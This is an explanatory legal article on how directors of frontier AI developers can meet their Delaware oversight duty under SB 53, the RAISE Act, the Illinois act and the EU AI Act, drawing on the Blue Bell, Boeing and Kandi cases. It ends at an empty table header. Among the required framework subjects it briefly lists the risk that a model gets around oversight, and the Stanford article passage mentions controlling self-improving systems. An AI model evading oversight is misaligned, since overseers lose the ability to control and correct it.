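# Reporting to the board on frontier AI laws: what directors of AI developers should see, how often, and through which committee

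## What duty do directors owe, and which AI laws does it attach to?

Shareholders elect a corporation's directors to supervise its managers. In the United States, the state that charters a company sets its directors' duties, and Delaware has chartered more large American companies than any other state. One duty of Delaware directors is oversight, which requires a good-faith effort to monitor whether the company obeys the law. Lawyers also call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company. Most of the suits that followed concerned older regulated industries such as banking, food and medicine.

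Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each placed duties on the companies that train the largest AI models, including publishing a safety framework, reporting serious incidents and answering regulators. None of these laws lets a shareholder sue over a breach. But if a breach costs the company money, Delaware law lets shareholders ask a court, under fairly strict conditions, whether the directors had any means of learning that the breach was coming.

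### Who sues, and why directors usually win

When wrongdoing inside a company costs it money, the legal claim against whoever was responsible belongs to the company, and the board ordinarily decides whether to pursue it. Since few boards would choose to sue their own members, the law allows a shareholder to bring the claim on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. Any money recovered goes to the company, so a shareholder with 0.01% of the shares gains only about $5,000, indirectly, from a $50 million recovery. Shareholders still bring these suits because courts award fees to the lawyers who bring them successfully, and because pension funds and similar investors hold enough shares for the recovery to matter to them.

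Most complaints against directors are about decisions that turned out badly, and these nearly always fail. Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors who made a decision informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. To overcome it, a shareholder must show, for example, a conflict of interest or a grossly negligent decision-making process. The usual justification is that directors who had to pay for losses from risky decisions would stop taking risks, while shareholders can spread their money over many companies and would rather directors took them.

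Delaware also protects directors by allowing a company to write into its charter that they will owe no damages for breaching the duty of care, which is the duty to be diligent and informed. Nearly all large companies do this. The clause cannot cover a breach of the duty of loyalty or conduct that was not in good faith, so in practice directors can be made to pay damages only on those claims.

If an AI developer's board reads the test results for a new model, hears the objections and approves the release, the business judgment rule protects the board however wrong the decision was, even if the model does great harm. If the board never asked for test results and had no arrangement for receiving them, it made no decision for the rule to protect, and the duty of oversight applies instead.

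### The two-part test

For decades the duty hardly existed. Delaware's highest court held in 1963 that directors did not need to look for illegal conduct until something gave them reason to suspect it.

The change came in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), decided by William Allen, chancellor (chief judge) of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases without a jury. After a four-year federal investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it, Caremark paid out about $250 million. Shareholders sued the directors, and the two sides settled. To decide whether the settlement was fair, Allen had to judge how strong the claims were. He thought them weak, and he approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing and the company promised, among other things, a compliance committee of directors that would meet at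 least four times a year.

The lasting part of the opinion was its account of the directors' duty. A board must try in good faith to see that the company has an information and reporting system that can bring legal problems to the board's attention. Directors would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to try.

Strictly, this was one trial judge's reasoning on the way to approving a settlement. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court made it the law of the state, holding that Caremark "articulates the necessary conditions for assessing director oversight liability." A shareholder can satisfy those conditions in either of two ways:

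1. By showing that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls. This is a first-prong claim.
2. By showing that the directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention. This is a second-prong claim, and it usually rests on red flags, meaning warnings that reached the board and called for a response.

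Either way, the shareholder must also show bad faith, which here means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. In a case about a severance payment at Disney, Delaware's courts had already said that bad faith covers a director who acts for a purpose other than the company's good, one who intends to break the law, and one who deliberately ignores a known duty to act. Oversight claims allege the last of these.

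Even gross negligence does not meet this standard. Directors of an AI developer who wrongly assume that incident reports are going to the audit committee have been careless. But if the general counsel tells them in January that a new statute requires such reports and that nobody has arranged for the board to see them, and they do nothing until December, a court could infer that they knew they were failing in their duty. Direct evidence of a director's state of mind hardly ever exists, so a first-prong case depends on showing that the duty was so obvious, and the effort to meet it so completely lacking, that the directors must have known.

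*Stone v. Ritter* shows that a compliance system can protect directors even when it fails. Employees of AmSouth, a bank, had not filed the reports of suspicious transactions that federal money-laundering law required, and AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The court refused to treat the employees' failure as proof that the directors had acted in bad faith. KPMG Forensic Services, the accounting firm's investigative arm, had examined the bank's compliance program and described a responsible officer, a dedicated department, training, and regular reports to the board. *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a summary by the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, attributes the outcome largely to that KPMG report.

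Shareholders in *Caremark* had pleaded a breach of the duty of care. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* explains that the court in *Stone* instead treated good faith as a condition of the duty of loyalty, and held that a director can be disloyal without having a conflict of interest. The Delaware firm Morris James took this as a sign of how high the standard for liability had become. That seems right, but the change also leaves the few directors who lose these cases with less protection. Because an oversight failure is a breach of loyalty, the charter clause that excuses carelessness does not cover it, and the company may not reimburse a director who acted in bad faith.

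### The demand requirement

Most oversight suits end before anyone has handed over a document or answered a question under oath, because of Court of Chancery Rule 23.1. The claim belongs to the company, so the rule requires a shareholder who wants to take it over to either ask the board to bring it (the "demand") or explain in the complaint, with specific facts, why asking would be futile. Shareholders almost always choose the second option, because making the demand concedes that the board is fit to consider it, and the board will normally refuse.

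Asking the board to sue is futile if at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. Under the test Delaware has used since 2021, a director is disqualified if he or she gained personally from the alleged wrongdoing, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone in either position. On a board of nine, the shareholder has to disqualify at least five directors.

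In an oversight suit the alleged wrongdoing seldom enriches the directors, so the shareholder generally has to rely on the likelihood that they will be held liable. Directors face a substantial likelihood of liability only if the complaint contains particular facts suggesting that they acted in bad faith. Deciding the preliminary question therefore means deciding most of the case. In *Stone v. Ritter*, for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed the suit for failure to comply with Rule 23.1, and the full Supreme Court affirmed.

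The judge at this stage reads the complaint and the documents it relies on, accepts the specific facts alleged as true and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favor. There is no discovery, the process by which each side can compel the other to produce emails and testimony. Before suing, however, a shareholder can make a books-and-records demand, a request under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law to inspect certain company records, chiefly board minutes and the papers that went with them. A first-prong claim depends on those documents. If they never mention a legal duty at the center of the business, the shareholder cites the omission in the complaint, and the directors have to respond using the same limited records.

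### Why the duty is strongest where a statute binds the company

Shareholders have tried to extend the oversight duty beyond legal compliance to the other things directors monitor. After the 2008 financial crisis, Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors for failing to monitor the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages, pointing to public warnings of a housing bubble. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claims in 2009. Companies exist to take business risks, and the business judgment rule forbids judges from holding directors liable for misjudging them.

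Legal compliance is different, because a board has no discretion to break the law, even if doing so would be profitable. A statute also makes bad faith easier to infer, because it specifies a document, a deadline and an authority, and a director can hardly claim that nobody could have known what to monitor. The Delaware Supreme Court relied on reasoning of this kind in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), when it allowed a suit against the directors of an ice cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety. Courts have since used "mission critical" to describe a legal duty so central to the business that the board itself must monitor it.

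Large AI developers have had a legal duty to follow their own safety policies since January 1, 2026. Before then, the policies were voluntary, and departing from them was a business risk. A board that allowed it might have embarrassed the company or misled investors, but a shareholder who complained that the board had not monitored the danger would have been close to the Citigroup plaintiffs' position. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) now requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. A developer that breaks its own framework is liable for a civil penalty. New York and Illinois have enacted the same rule.

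These statutes, however, don't set a required level of safety, and each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. How cautious to be is therefore mostly a business judgment, and a board that adopts an undemanding framework and makes sure the company follows it has gone a long way toward meeting its duty of oversight. That duty covers the commitments the company has made and the filings and reports the statutes require. Delaware law probably won't hold directors responsible for the dangers of AI in general.

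Shareholders do not need a private right of action under the state AI acts to bring a derivative suit. They sue over the directors' breach of a duty owed to the company, and use the statute only to show what the directors should have been watching. AmSouth's shareholders had no right to sue under the money-laundering laws, but the court did not dismiss their case on that ground. One objection is that legislators deliberately kept private parties out of enforcement. The state attorney general sues for the main penalties, and in New York and Illinois a state agency can itself levy the daily fines for a missing or false disclosure statement. Those two states' acts also expressly deny any private right of action. However, all three state acts preserve existing rights and remedies under other law.

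The other objection, that the state fines are too small for the duty to be mission critical, has some force on damages but much less on whether the duty exists. For a company with revenue of just over $500 million, the smallest these acts bind in full, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A derivative suit recovers what the company lost, and $1 million would hardly cover the legal fees. But whether the duty exists depends on how central it is to the business, and it is hard to think of a more central one for a company that does little except train and sell frontier models. The argument is more open for a conglomerate that also sells advertising or groceries. The larger losses would come from whatever lay behind the violation: an incident, an investigation, lost customers, or a European fine.

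### The four regimes

The three state laws define their main terms in nearly the same words. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such a model has the full set of duties if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The statutory term for this kind of company is "large frontier developer", and "covered developer" is a shorter name for the same thing. Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties, including incident reports and a basic public report on each new model.

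| Regime | Companies bound | Start date | Authority | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered developers in full; smaller frontier developers in part | January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | January 1, 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |
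| Illinois, Public Act 104-0538 | Covered developers in full; smaller frontier developers in part | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations (a presumption), and of others the Commission designates | Duties August 2, 2025; fines August 2, 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

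The revenue test counts all revenue, from AI or anything else, including affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory controlled by a rich parent company is a covered developer from the day it starts training a large enough model. The computing test includes fine-tuning and other later modifications, so a model that started below the threshold can cross it. A developer also meets the computing test once it begins a training run intended to use that much computing power. Boards of companies near either threshold therefore need someone to tell them each January, and before each large training run, whether the company has become a covered developer, so that they don't first learn it from the Attorney General.

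#### California

SB 53 is the only one of the state laws in force, and the simplest to enforce. A covered developer faces a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, fails to report a critical safety incident (one of four events the act defines), or departs from its framework. The maximum penalty is the same for a tenth violation as for a first. The act does not specify whether five late documents count as one violation or five. Because the maximum is so low, how violations are counted might matter more.

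One provision of the act mentions directors directly. It requires a covered developer to share reports from its anonymous internal channel with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Illinois has the same rule, but New York's act does not require such a channel.

#### New York

Published summaries of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act disagree because the law has had two versions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the original as covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. The original penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE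 Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the earlier article and replaced it with one that uses California's revenue test. The enacted penalty provision, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), caps the fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Summaries that still give the larger figures describe a version that never took effect.

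New York, unlike California, requires a disclosure statement that names the developer's owners and contact people. No covered developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one. The daily fine for not having one is small ($365,000 for a full year), but the prohibition is a serious restriction. The new office may also write rules, including further reporting requirements, so a board that reads only the statute may soon miss some of them. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) confirms the start date of January 1, 2027.

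#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further than the other two by requiring a covered developer to hire an independent auditor every year and making it a violation to skip the audit. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

The 2028 date in the Illinois act appears only in the subsections on the framework and the audit. The disclosure statement has its own date, January 1, 2027, and developers must renew it every year, compared with every two years in New York. The provisions on incident reports, whistleblowers, transparency reports and the internal-use risk summary (a periodic report to the state on the dangers of the developer's own use of its models) have no later date. The safer reading is that a developer owes all of these from the start of 2027, a year before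 Illinois requires the framework that some of them refer to. California already requires a framework, so a developer bound by both acts should already have one.

#### The European Union

The EU's threshold for computing power is a tenth of the states', and the EU has no revenue test. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A company may therefore owe the heavier European duties for a model that no American state regulates.

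Providers have owed these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect six days before that, on July 27. The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. They did not change the rules for general-purpose models, according to the consolidated timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement had begun on August 2. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the same date and adds that models already on the market before the duties began generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

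The maximum EU fine is far larger than any in the states. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it is the larger of 3% of worldwide turnover and €15 million. The percentage sets the limit above a turnover of €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission sets the amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and takes account of commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show compliance. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026) describes technical talks with providers as the Commission's first tool, so the largest fines may not come soon.

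Article 101 covers negligent infringements as well as intentional ones, and most penalties under the state acts likewise apply regardless of anyone's state of mind. A company can therefore be penalized for a lapse for which none of its directors is liable, since directors are liable only for bad faith. It is less certain that a Delaware court would treat a European regulation as mission critical than an American statute, but I see no good reason in the test itself to distinguish them. The regulation binds the company, the company pays the fine, and its directors have no more authority to ignore EU law than California law.

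#### Federal preemption

Federal law could still preempt the state laws. A December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard," but an executive order does not by itself displace a state statute. In March 2026, Cooley still described the state laws as filling the absence of federal legislation. SB 53 ceases to apply only to the extent that federal law preempts it.

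### Which developers have Delaware directors

The law of the state where a company is incorporated sets its directors' duties, wherever the company has its offices or trains its models. At the start of 2026, Alphabet (the parent of Google and Google DeepMind), Amazon and Meta were Delaware corporations. So were Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Directors of a public benefit corporation still owe the duty of oversight. Microsoft is a Washington corporation. Elon Musk's xAI began as a Nevada company and was acquired in February 2026 by SpaceX, which had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

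Nevada and Texas make it harder to hold directors liable. A Nevada statute allows damages only where a director's breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, and a 2025 Texas statute sets a similar bar for listed companies and for others that opt in. Texas also lets such a company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of its shares, for bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion.

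## What was missing at the companies whose directors could be sued?

Delaware's courts have never listed what a board's reporting system must contain. They rule on one complaint at a time and dismiss most of them. The best evidence of what judges looked for and did not find comes from three suits they allowed to proceed, against the directors of an ice cream maker, an aircraft manufacturer and a maker of electric-car parts. The judges decided only whether to dismiss these suits, not whether any director was liable.

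### Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. In early 2015, listeria, a bacterium that can contaminate food, spread from its plants to its customers, and three people died. The company recalled every product, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it accepted a private equity investment on terms that diluted existing shareholders, one of whom sued.

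Managers had known of sanitation problems for years. From 2009 on, federal and state inspectors cited the plants for condensation dripping into cartons, standing water and open containers of ingredients. The company's tests for listeria came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. The board's minutes mention none of this. The directors met on January 29, 2014, five days after a laboratory had reported a second positive result from the Oklahoma plant, and the minutes record no discussion of it. The minutes refer to sanitation only once that year, in September, when the head of operations told the directors that an outside audit had gone well. The directors first discussed the problem on February 25, 2015, two days after the first recall.

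The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. It reasoned that Blue Bell did have controls, and that the shareholder was really complaining that they had not worked. The Delaware Supreme Court, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), reversed, because nothing in the complaint or the minutes suggested that any of those controls reached the board. It named six gaps:

1. No board committee dealt with food safety.
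2. No regular process required managers to keep the board informed about food-safety practices, risks or reports.
3. The board had no schedule, such as quarterly or twice a year, for considering food-safety risks.
4. Managers received reports containing red or at least yellow flags, and the minutes give no sign that the directors heard of them.
5. Managers gave the board some favorable information about food safety, but not the important reports that presented a very different picture.
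6. Nothing in the record of board meetings suggested any regular discussion of food safety.

The directors answered that Blue Bell had safety manuals for its employees, commissioned audits and underwent regular government inspections. The court thought this showed only that managers were following the law "in a nominal way." An AI developer could likewise publish its frontier AI framework, send California its internal-use risk summaries and have outside evaluators test its models without any director knowing about it. If its lawyers cited those steps to defend the board, they would be making the same argument as Blue Bell's directors.

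Blue Bell's directors also pointed out that managers regularly briefed them on operations. The court replied that managers probably mention some operational issue at every board meeting of every company, so if such briefings were enough, the duty of oversight would mean nothing. The case settled in 2020 for $60 million.

### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing was far larger than Blue Bell and had more elaborate governance, including an audit committee whose job included overseeing risk. But in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found nearly the same gaps. The audit committee concentrated on financial risk, and no committee had direct responsibility for airplane safety. The board did not discuss safety regularly, and no rule required managers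 to report on it. When managers chose to report on safety, what they told directors was favorable or concerned business strategy, and the warnings managers received did not reach the board.

Zurn also had evidence that the directors knew their duty. They had publicly described safety monitoring that, on the facts alleged, they had not done, and people who make such claims presumably know that they should monitor safety. This is a particular risk for AI developers because California requires a covered developer's framework to describe its internal governance. If a company states in its published framework that the board reviews catastrophic risk, but the minutes record no such review, the company may have made a false statement under the statute, and a shareholder has evidence that the directors understood what they were failing to do.

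The ruling also makes it harder to confine *Marchand* to companies with one product. Boeing sells military aircraft and satellites as well as airliners, and Zurn still treated airplane safety as mission critical. That weakens any argument by a conglomerate such as Alphabet that frontier models are only one of its many businesses. The argument still has some force, because airliners were a much larger part of Boeing than frontier models are of most conglomerates.

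The claim survived on both prongs, and it survived on the second because the first crash was a red flag that the directors allegedly ignored. The parties settled for governance reforms and $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

### Kandi

Kandi Technologies, a Delaware company based in China, had a committee expressly responsible for the subject at issue, financial reporting, whereas Blue Bell and Boeing had no such committee for theirs. In March 2014 Kandi disclosed that it had inadequate controls over related-party transactions (deals with people or companies connected to its own insiders) and promised to fix them. Three years later it announced that nobody should rely on its accounts for 2014 through the third quarter of 2016.

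The audit committee met five times between May 2014 and August 2016, for a total of three hours and 45 minutes. After two meetings in May 2014, the members did not meet for more than nine months, then waited another year before meeting again. Both times, they seem to have met because an annual report needed their approval. At the 30-minute meeting in March 2016, managers described the year's related-party dealings as mainly battery sales. Two weeks later, the members signed a written consent ratifying $42 million of transactions with the same counterparty.

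In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a suit against the directors of Kandi Technologies. The directors relied on their audit committee, internal audit department, code of ethics and independent auditor, which he called "the trappings of oversight." He wrote that directors may rely on managers in good faith but need some monitoring system of their own, and that these directors appeared to have followed management blindly. The ruling draws on both prongs of the *Caremark* test, since the directors also had plain notice that the controls were weak.

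Missing documents did as much damage as short meetings. According to the minutes, the committee had reviewed certain policies and procedures on related-party deals. Kandi did not produce these documents in response to the shareholder's books-and-records demand, and it had formally agreed that anything it left out either did not exist or was privileged. Laster inferred that the documents either did not exist or put no real limits on the insiders.

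The directors also argued that the company had lost nothing, since the corrected accounts showed the same net income. Laster held that the costs of the restatement and the resulting lawsuits, and the damage to the company's reputation, were enough harm for the suit to proceed. The same reasoning would help a shareholder suing over a fine of only $1 million against an AI developer. The case was still going in November 2024, when the Delaware Supreme Court considered a request for an early appeal in *Hu v. Hughes* (2024).

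### Boards that had done enough

General Motors recalled 28 million vehicles over faulty ignition switches, after customers had died. Its shareholders had a harder case than Blue Bell's shareholders, because company records showed that GM's board regularly reviewed how the company managed risk, identified the top risks and received presentations on product safety and quality. The shareholders therefore argued that the directors should have had a system that told them specifically about deaths and serious injuries from defects. The Delaware Court of Chancery treated this as a complaint that the system should have been better, and dismissed it in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (2015). The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (2016).

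GM's directors probably would have lost under a strict reading of the fourth gap in *Marchand*, since warnings about the switches had not reached them. But *Marchand* cites the GM decision with approval. The difference seems to be that GM's directors regularly received information about product safety, even though it left out the most important warnings.

The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit against Marriott's directors in October 2021, less than a month after the first Boeing ruling. Hackers had broken into the reservation system of the hotel group Starwood before Marriott bought it in 2016. They were still inside after the purchase and reached the personal data of up to 500 million guests. Managers had regularly briefed Marriott's board and its audit committee on cybersecurity, and the company had hired outside consultants. The shareholders argued that reports of weaknesses in Starwood's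 security were red flags, but the court concluded that managers were telling the board about the problem while they tried to fix it. It also found no sign that the directors had knowingly let Marriott break the law.

The SolarWinds case shows roughly how little a board can do and still win in court. Hackers hid malicious code in an update to the company's software and used it to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity. One of them received a single briefing on it in February 2019, and the full board did not discuss cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the discovery of the attack. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022, reasoning that poor communication between a committee and the full board is not the same as making no attempt at a reporting system.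 The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

SolarWinds is a poor standard for AI developers. The hackers were criminals outside the company, and the shareholders identified no statute that SolarWinds had broken. The court therefore treated the attack as a business risk, and remarked that no Delaware case had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk. Covered developers are bound by statute, so their directors could not rely on that point as much.

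### The second Boeing suit and other recent rulings

The most useful recent decision is *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), another Boeing case. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Shareholders sued, but the board now had the system required by the earlier settlement. They could hardly argue that no system existed, so they brought red-flag claims. Zurn dismissed the suit in the Delaware Court of Chancery on August 13, 2026.

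The opinion describes the new system in detail. A committee of independent directors with relevant expertise oversaw aerospace safety, and it met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received four kinds of report:

- a register of safety and quality risks, with progress on reducing them
- accounts of recent safety incidents, intended to reach directors within 24 hours of the company's learning of an event, or as soon as practicable
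- updates on the safety program, including the channel through which employees could raise concerns
- special reports on matters that needed the committee's attention

The full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and the audit committee received a yearly report on compliance risks. None of this prevented the blowout, and some of the reports showed problems that managers had failed to solve, such as improper certification of manufacturing steps, which had not improved after two years of effort. Zurn held that the directors had still done what the duty requires, and refused to treat the volume of reports they received as evidence of disloyalty.

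In July 2025 the Court of Chancery had also rejected an oversight claim against the directors of the drugmaker Corcept, because the shareholder had not alleged red flags that should have alerted them to an illegal scheme. Both rulings were based on the second prong and left the first-prong law of *Marchand* unchanged.

As of March 2026, no court had held the safety of self-improving AI systems to be mission critical, according to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*. It considers the safety of such systems a plausible candidate, but warns that Delaware courts have not automatically extended the idea from physical safety to software. In October 2025 Sarah Abrams, head of claims at the insurer Baleen Specialty, predicted that California's SB 53 could contribute to oversight suits, because its whistleblower rules will generate written complaints that shareholders can cite. Her article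 identifies no derivative suit over AI safety against an AI developer's directors. The case for applying *Marchand* to an AI developer rests on analogy.

These claims are hard to bring even at food and aircraft companies. BCLP's *Delaware Court of Chancery Again Declines to Dismiss a Caremark Oversight Failure Claim* (2020), a law firm's note on the Kandi case, counted three surviving claims within a year. *Three Is Not A Trend* (2020), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, disputes that this number shows a trend. Calculating a survival rate would also require the number of suits the courts dismissed in the same period. *Marchand* lists six earlier decisions in which the directors won, and repeats the old description of the claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

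### Five features to test a system by

The gaps that these courts named, and the arrangements that satisfied them, suggest five things to look for in an AI developer's system:

1. A committee of directors has express responsibility for the legal duty.
2. That committee, or the full board, considers the subject on a fixed schedule.
3. A standing rule requires managers to report, whether or not the news is good.
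4. The reports deal with the central legal duty itself.
5. Documents prove that the directors received the reports and discussed them.

The cases strongly support having a committee but do not require one. *Marchand* and the first Boeing ruling both list the lack of a committee as the first gap, and the board in the second Boeing case had one. But the Delaware Supreme Court also faulted Blue Bell for having no full-board process, which implies that such a process could have served instead. A small AI developer with five directors might reasonably have all of them handle the subject. The first Boeing case establishes fairly firmly that a committee with a general mandate for "risk" may not count if it spends its time on financial risk.

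All three surviving cases support the schedule. Blue Bell had no schedule, Boeing's directors did not discuss safety regularly, and Kandi's audit committee met only when the securities laws required it to. *Marchand* gives quarterly and twice-yearly meetings as examples, without requiring either. But SolarWinds' directors won even though there was only one committee briefing in more than two years. Since that case involved business risk, the safer inference for a company with statutory duties is that a long gap between reports is risky, though no court has said how long is too long.

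A rule that managers must report is probably the most important of the five. Blue Bell's and Boeing's directors both received information from managers, who decided what to send. The Delaware Supreme Court wanted reports on a "consistent and mandatory basis." If an AI developer's chief executive tells the board about safety testing only when a model has passed, the directors are in much the same position as Blue Bell's in September 2014, when they heard that the audit had gone well. In the GM case, however, the court did not insist on a rule that would have caught the particular defect, so a shareholder will have trouble with a claim that an existing reporting rule merely omitted something.

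The fourth feature also has firm support. Under *Marchand*, directors must monitor the company's "central compliance risks," and reports on operations did not satisfy that duty. A quarterly briefing on new models, customers and computing costs would not tell an AI developer's directors whether the company was following its framework or had filed its incident reports on time. A presentation on "AI risk" that never mentions the statutes would be better, and after GM it might be enough, but that could be disputed. The Stanford article advises general counsel to present the control of self-improving systems to directors as a safety and compliance obligation, because a record that treats it as an efficiency project looks more like SolarWinds, where bad faith is harder to plead.

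Proof of discussion differs from the other things that were missing because directors owe no separate duty to keep good minutes. It matters because most of these suits end at the motion to dismiss, when the court sees little else. In *Marchand* the judges relied on what the minutes left out, and in *Hughes* Laster drew inferences from documents that the company could not produce. Weil Gotshal (2021), a law firm commenting on the first Boeing decision, thought that documenting oversight was perhaps even more important for litigation than the oversight itself. That view is well supported as a description of how motions to dismiss work.

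### Whether the law needs all five

An obvious objection is that the courts require effort, while these features describe quality. In *Marchand*, the court said expressly that it was not examining the effectiveness of a system after the fact, and that directors have great discretion to design one suited to their business. It added that plaintiffs usually lose because they have to concede that some oversight system existed, such as a relevant committee, a regular protocol for reports to the board, or the use of outside monitors, auditors or consultants. If any one of these is enough, as the "or" suggests, an AI developer's board with a safety committee that meets and does some work has already defeated a first-prong claim, and the other four features are good practice with no legal significance.

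This is largely right as a statement of the minimum. A judge who found three of the five features at an AI developer would very likely dismiss the claim, and might dismiss it after finding only one. But the five features are not legal requirements for a board, and the lack of a fixed schedule does not by itself show that directors acted in bad faith.

But the Kandi case shows that courts do look at whether directors made a real effort, which requires looking to some extent at the quality of that effort. Kandi had a committee with a detailed charter, and its members did meet. Laster compared the responsibilities listed in the charter with the length and frequency of the meetings, and inferred that the members could not have been trying to do the job. A schedule, a reporting rule and a record of discussion would have countered that inference, so they are worth having even if none of them is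 compulsory.

Directors also cannot know in advance which feature of their oversight system will fail. Suppose the chair of an AI developer's safety committee resigns in March and nobody convenes the committee until the following January. If managers had a standing instruction to send compliance reports to every director, the board would still have a system. If the board relied entirely on the committee, a shareholder can plead that it had no system for ten months.

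An outside audit protects directors less than the list in *Marchand* might suggest, because its value depends on how the board uses it. Blue Bell had an outside sanitation auditor, but its directors received only one sentence about the result. Once the Illinois audit requirement takes effect, every developer it covers will have a report to show a court. Whether the report helps the directors will depend on whether they read the findings or heard only that the audit went well.

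## What should the board see when the safety framework changes or is tested?

California's SB 53 makes it a violation for a covered developer to depart from its own safety framework (§ 22757.15(a)), so the developer writes part of the law that binds it. If its framework commits it to testing every new model for usefulness in making biological weapons, releasing an untested model breaks California law, although the Legislature did not enact a testing rule. The developer can also remove the rule by amending its framework.

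*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them because companies hold much of the technical expertise. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. Blue Bell's directors only had to learn whether the company was obeying food-safety rules made by others. Because an AI developer writes its own rules, its directors also need to learn when managers propose to change them.

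### What the framework must cover

Section 22757.12(a) lists ten subjects on which the framework must describe the developer's approach:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting and testing the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards according to the test results
4. reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
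5. using outside assessors
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new public report
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing the company so that all of this happens
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

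The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same ten subjects (§ 10(a)). Under either act, the company decides what to promise on each subject, so it can make a promise harder to break by keeping it vague.

Directors should read subject 9 with particular care before publication, because shareholders can use an unkept promise of board review against them, as in the first Boeing case. The board should remove anything it doesn't intend to do.

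### Which papers directors need, and when

The statutes impose a duty at each stage of the framework's life, but none of these provisions mentions the board. The last two columns below are therefore a proposal based on what judges found missing at Blue Bell, Boeing and Kandi.

| Duty | California | Illinois | Paper for directors | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
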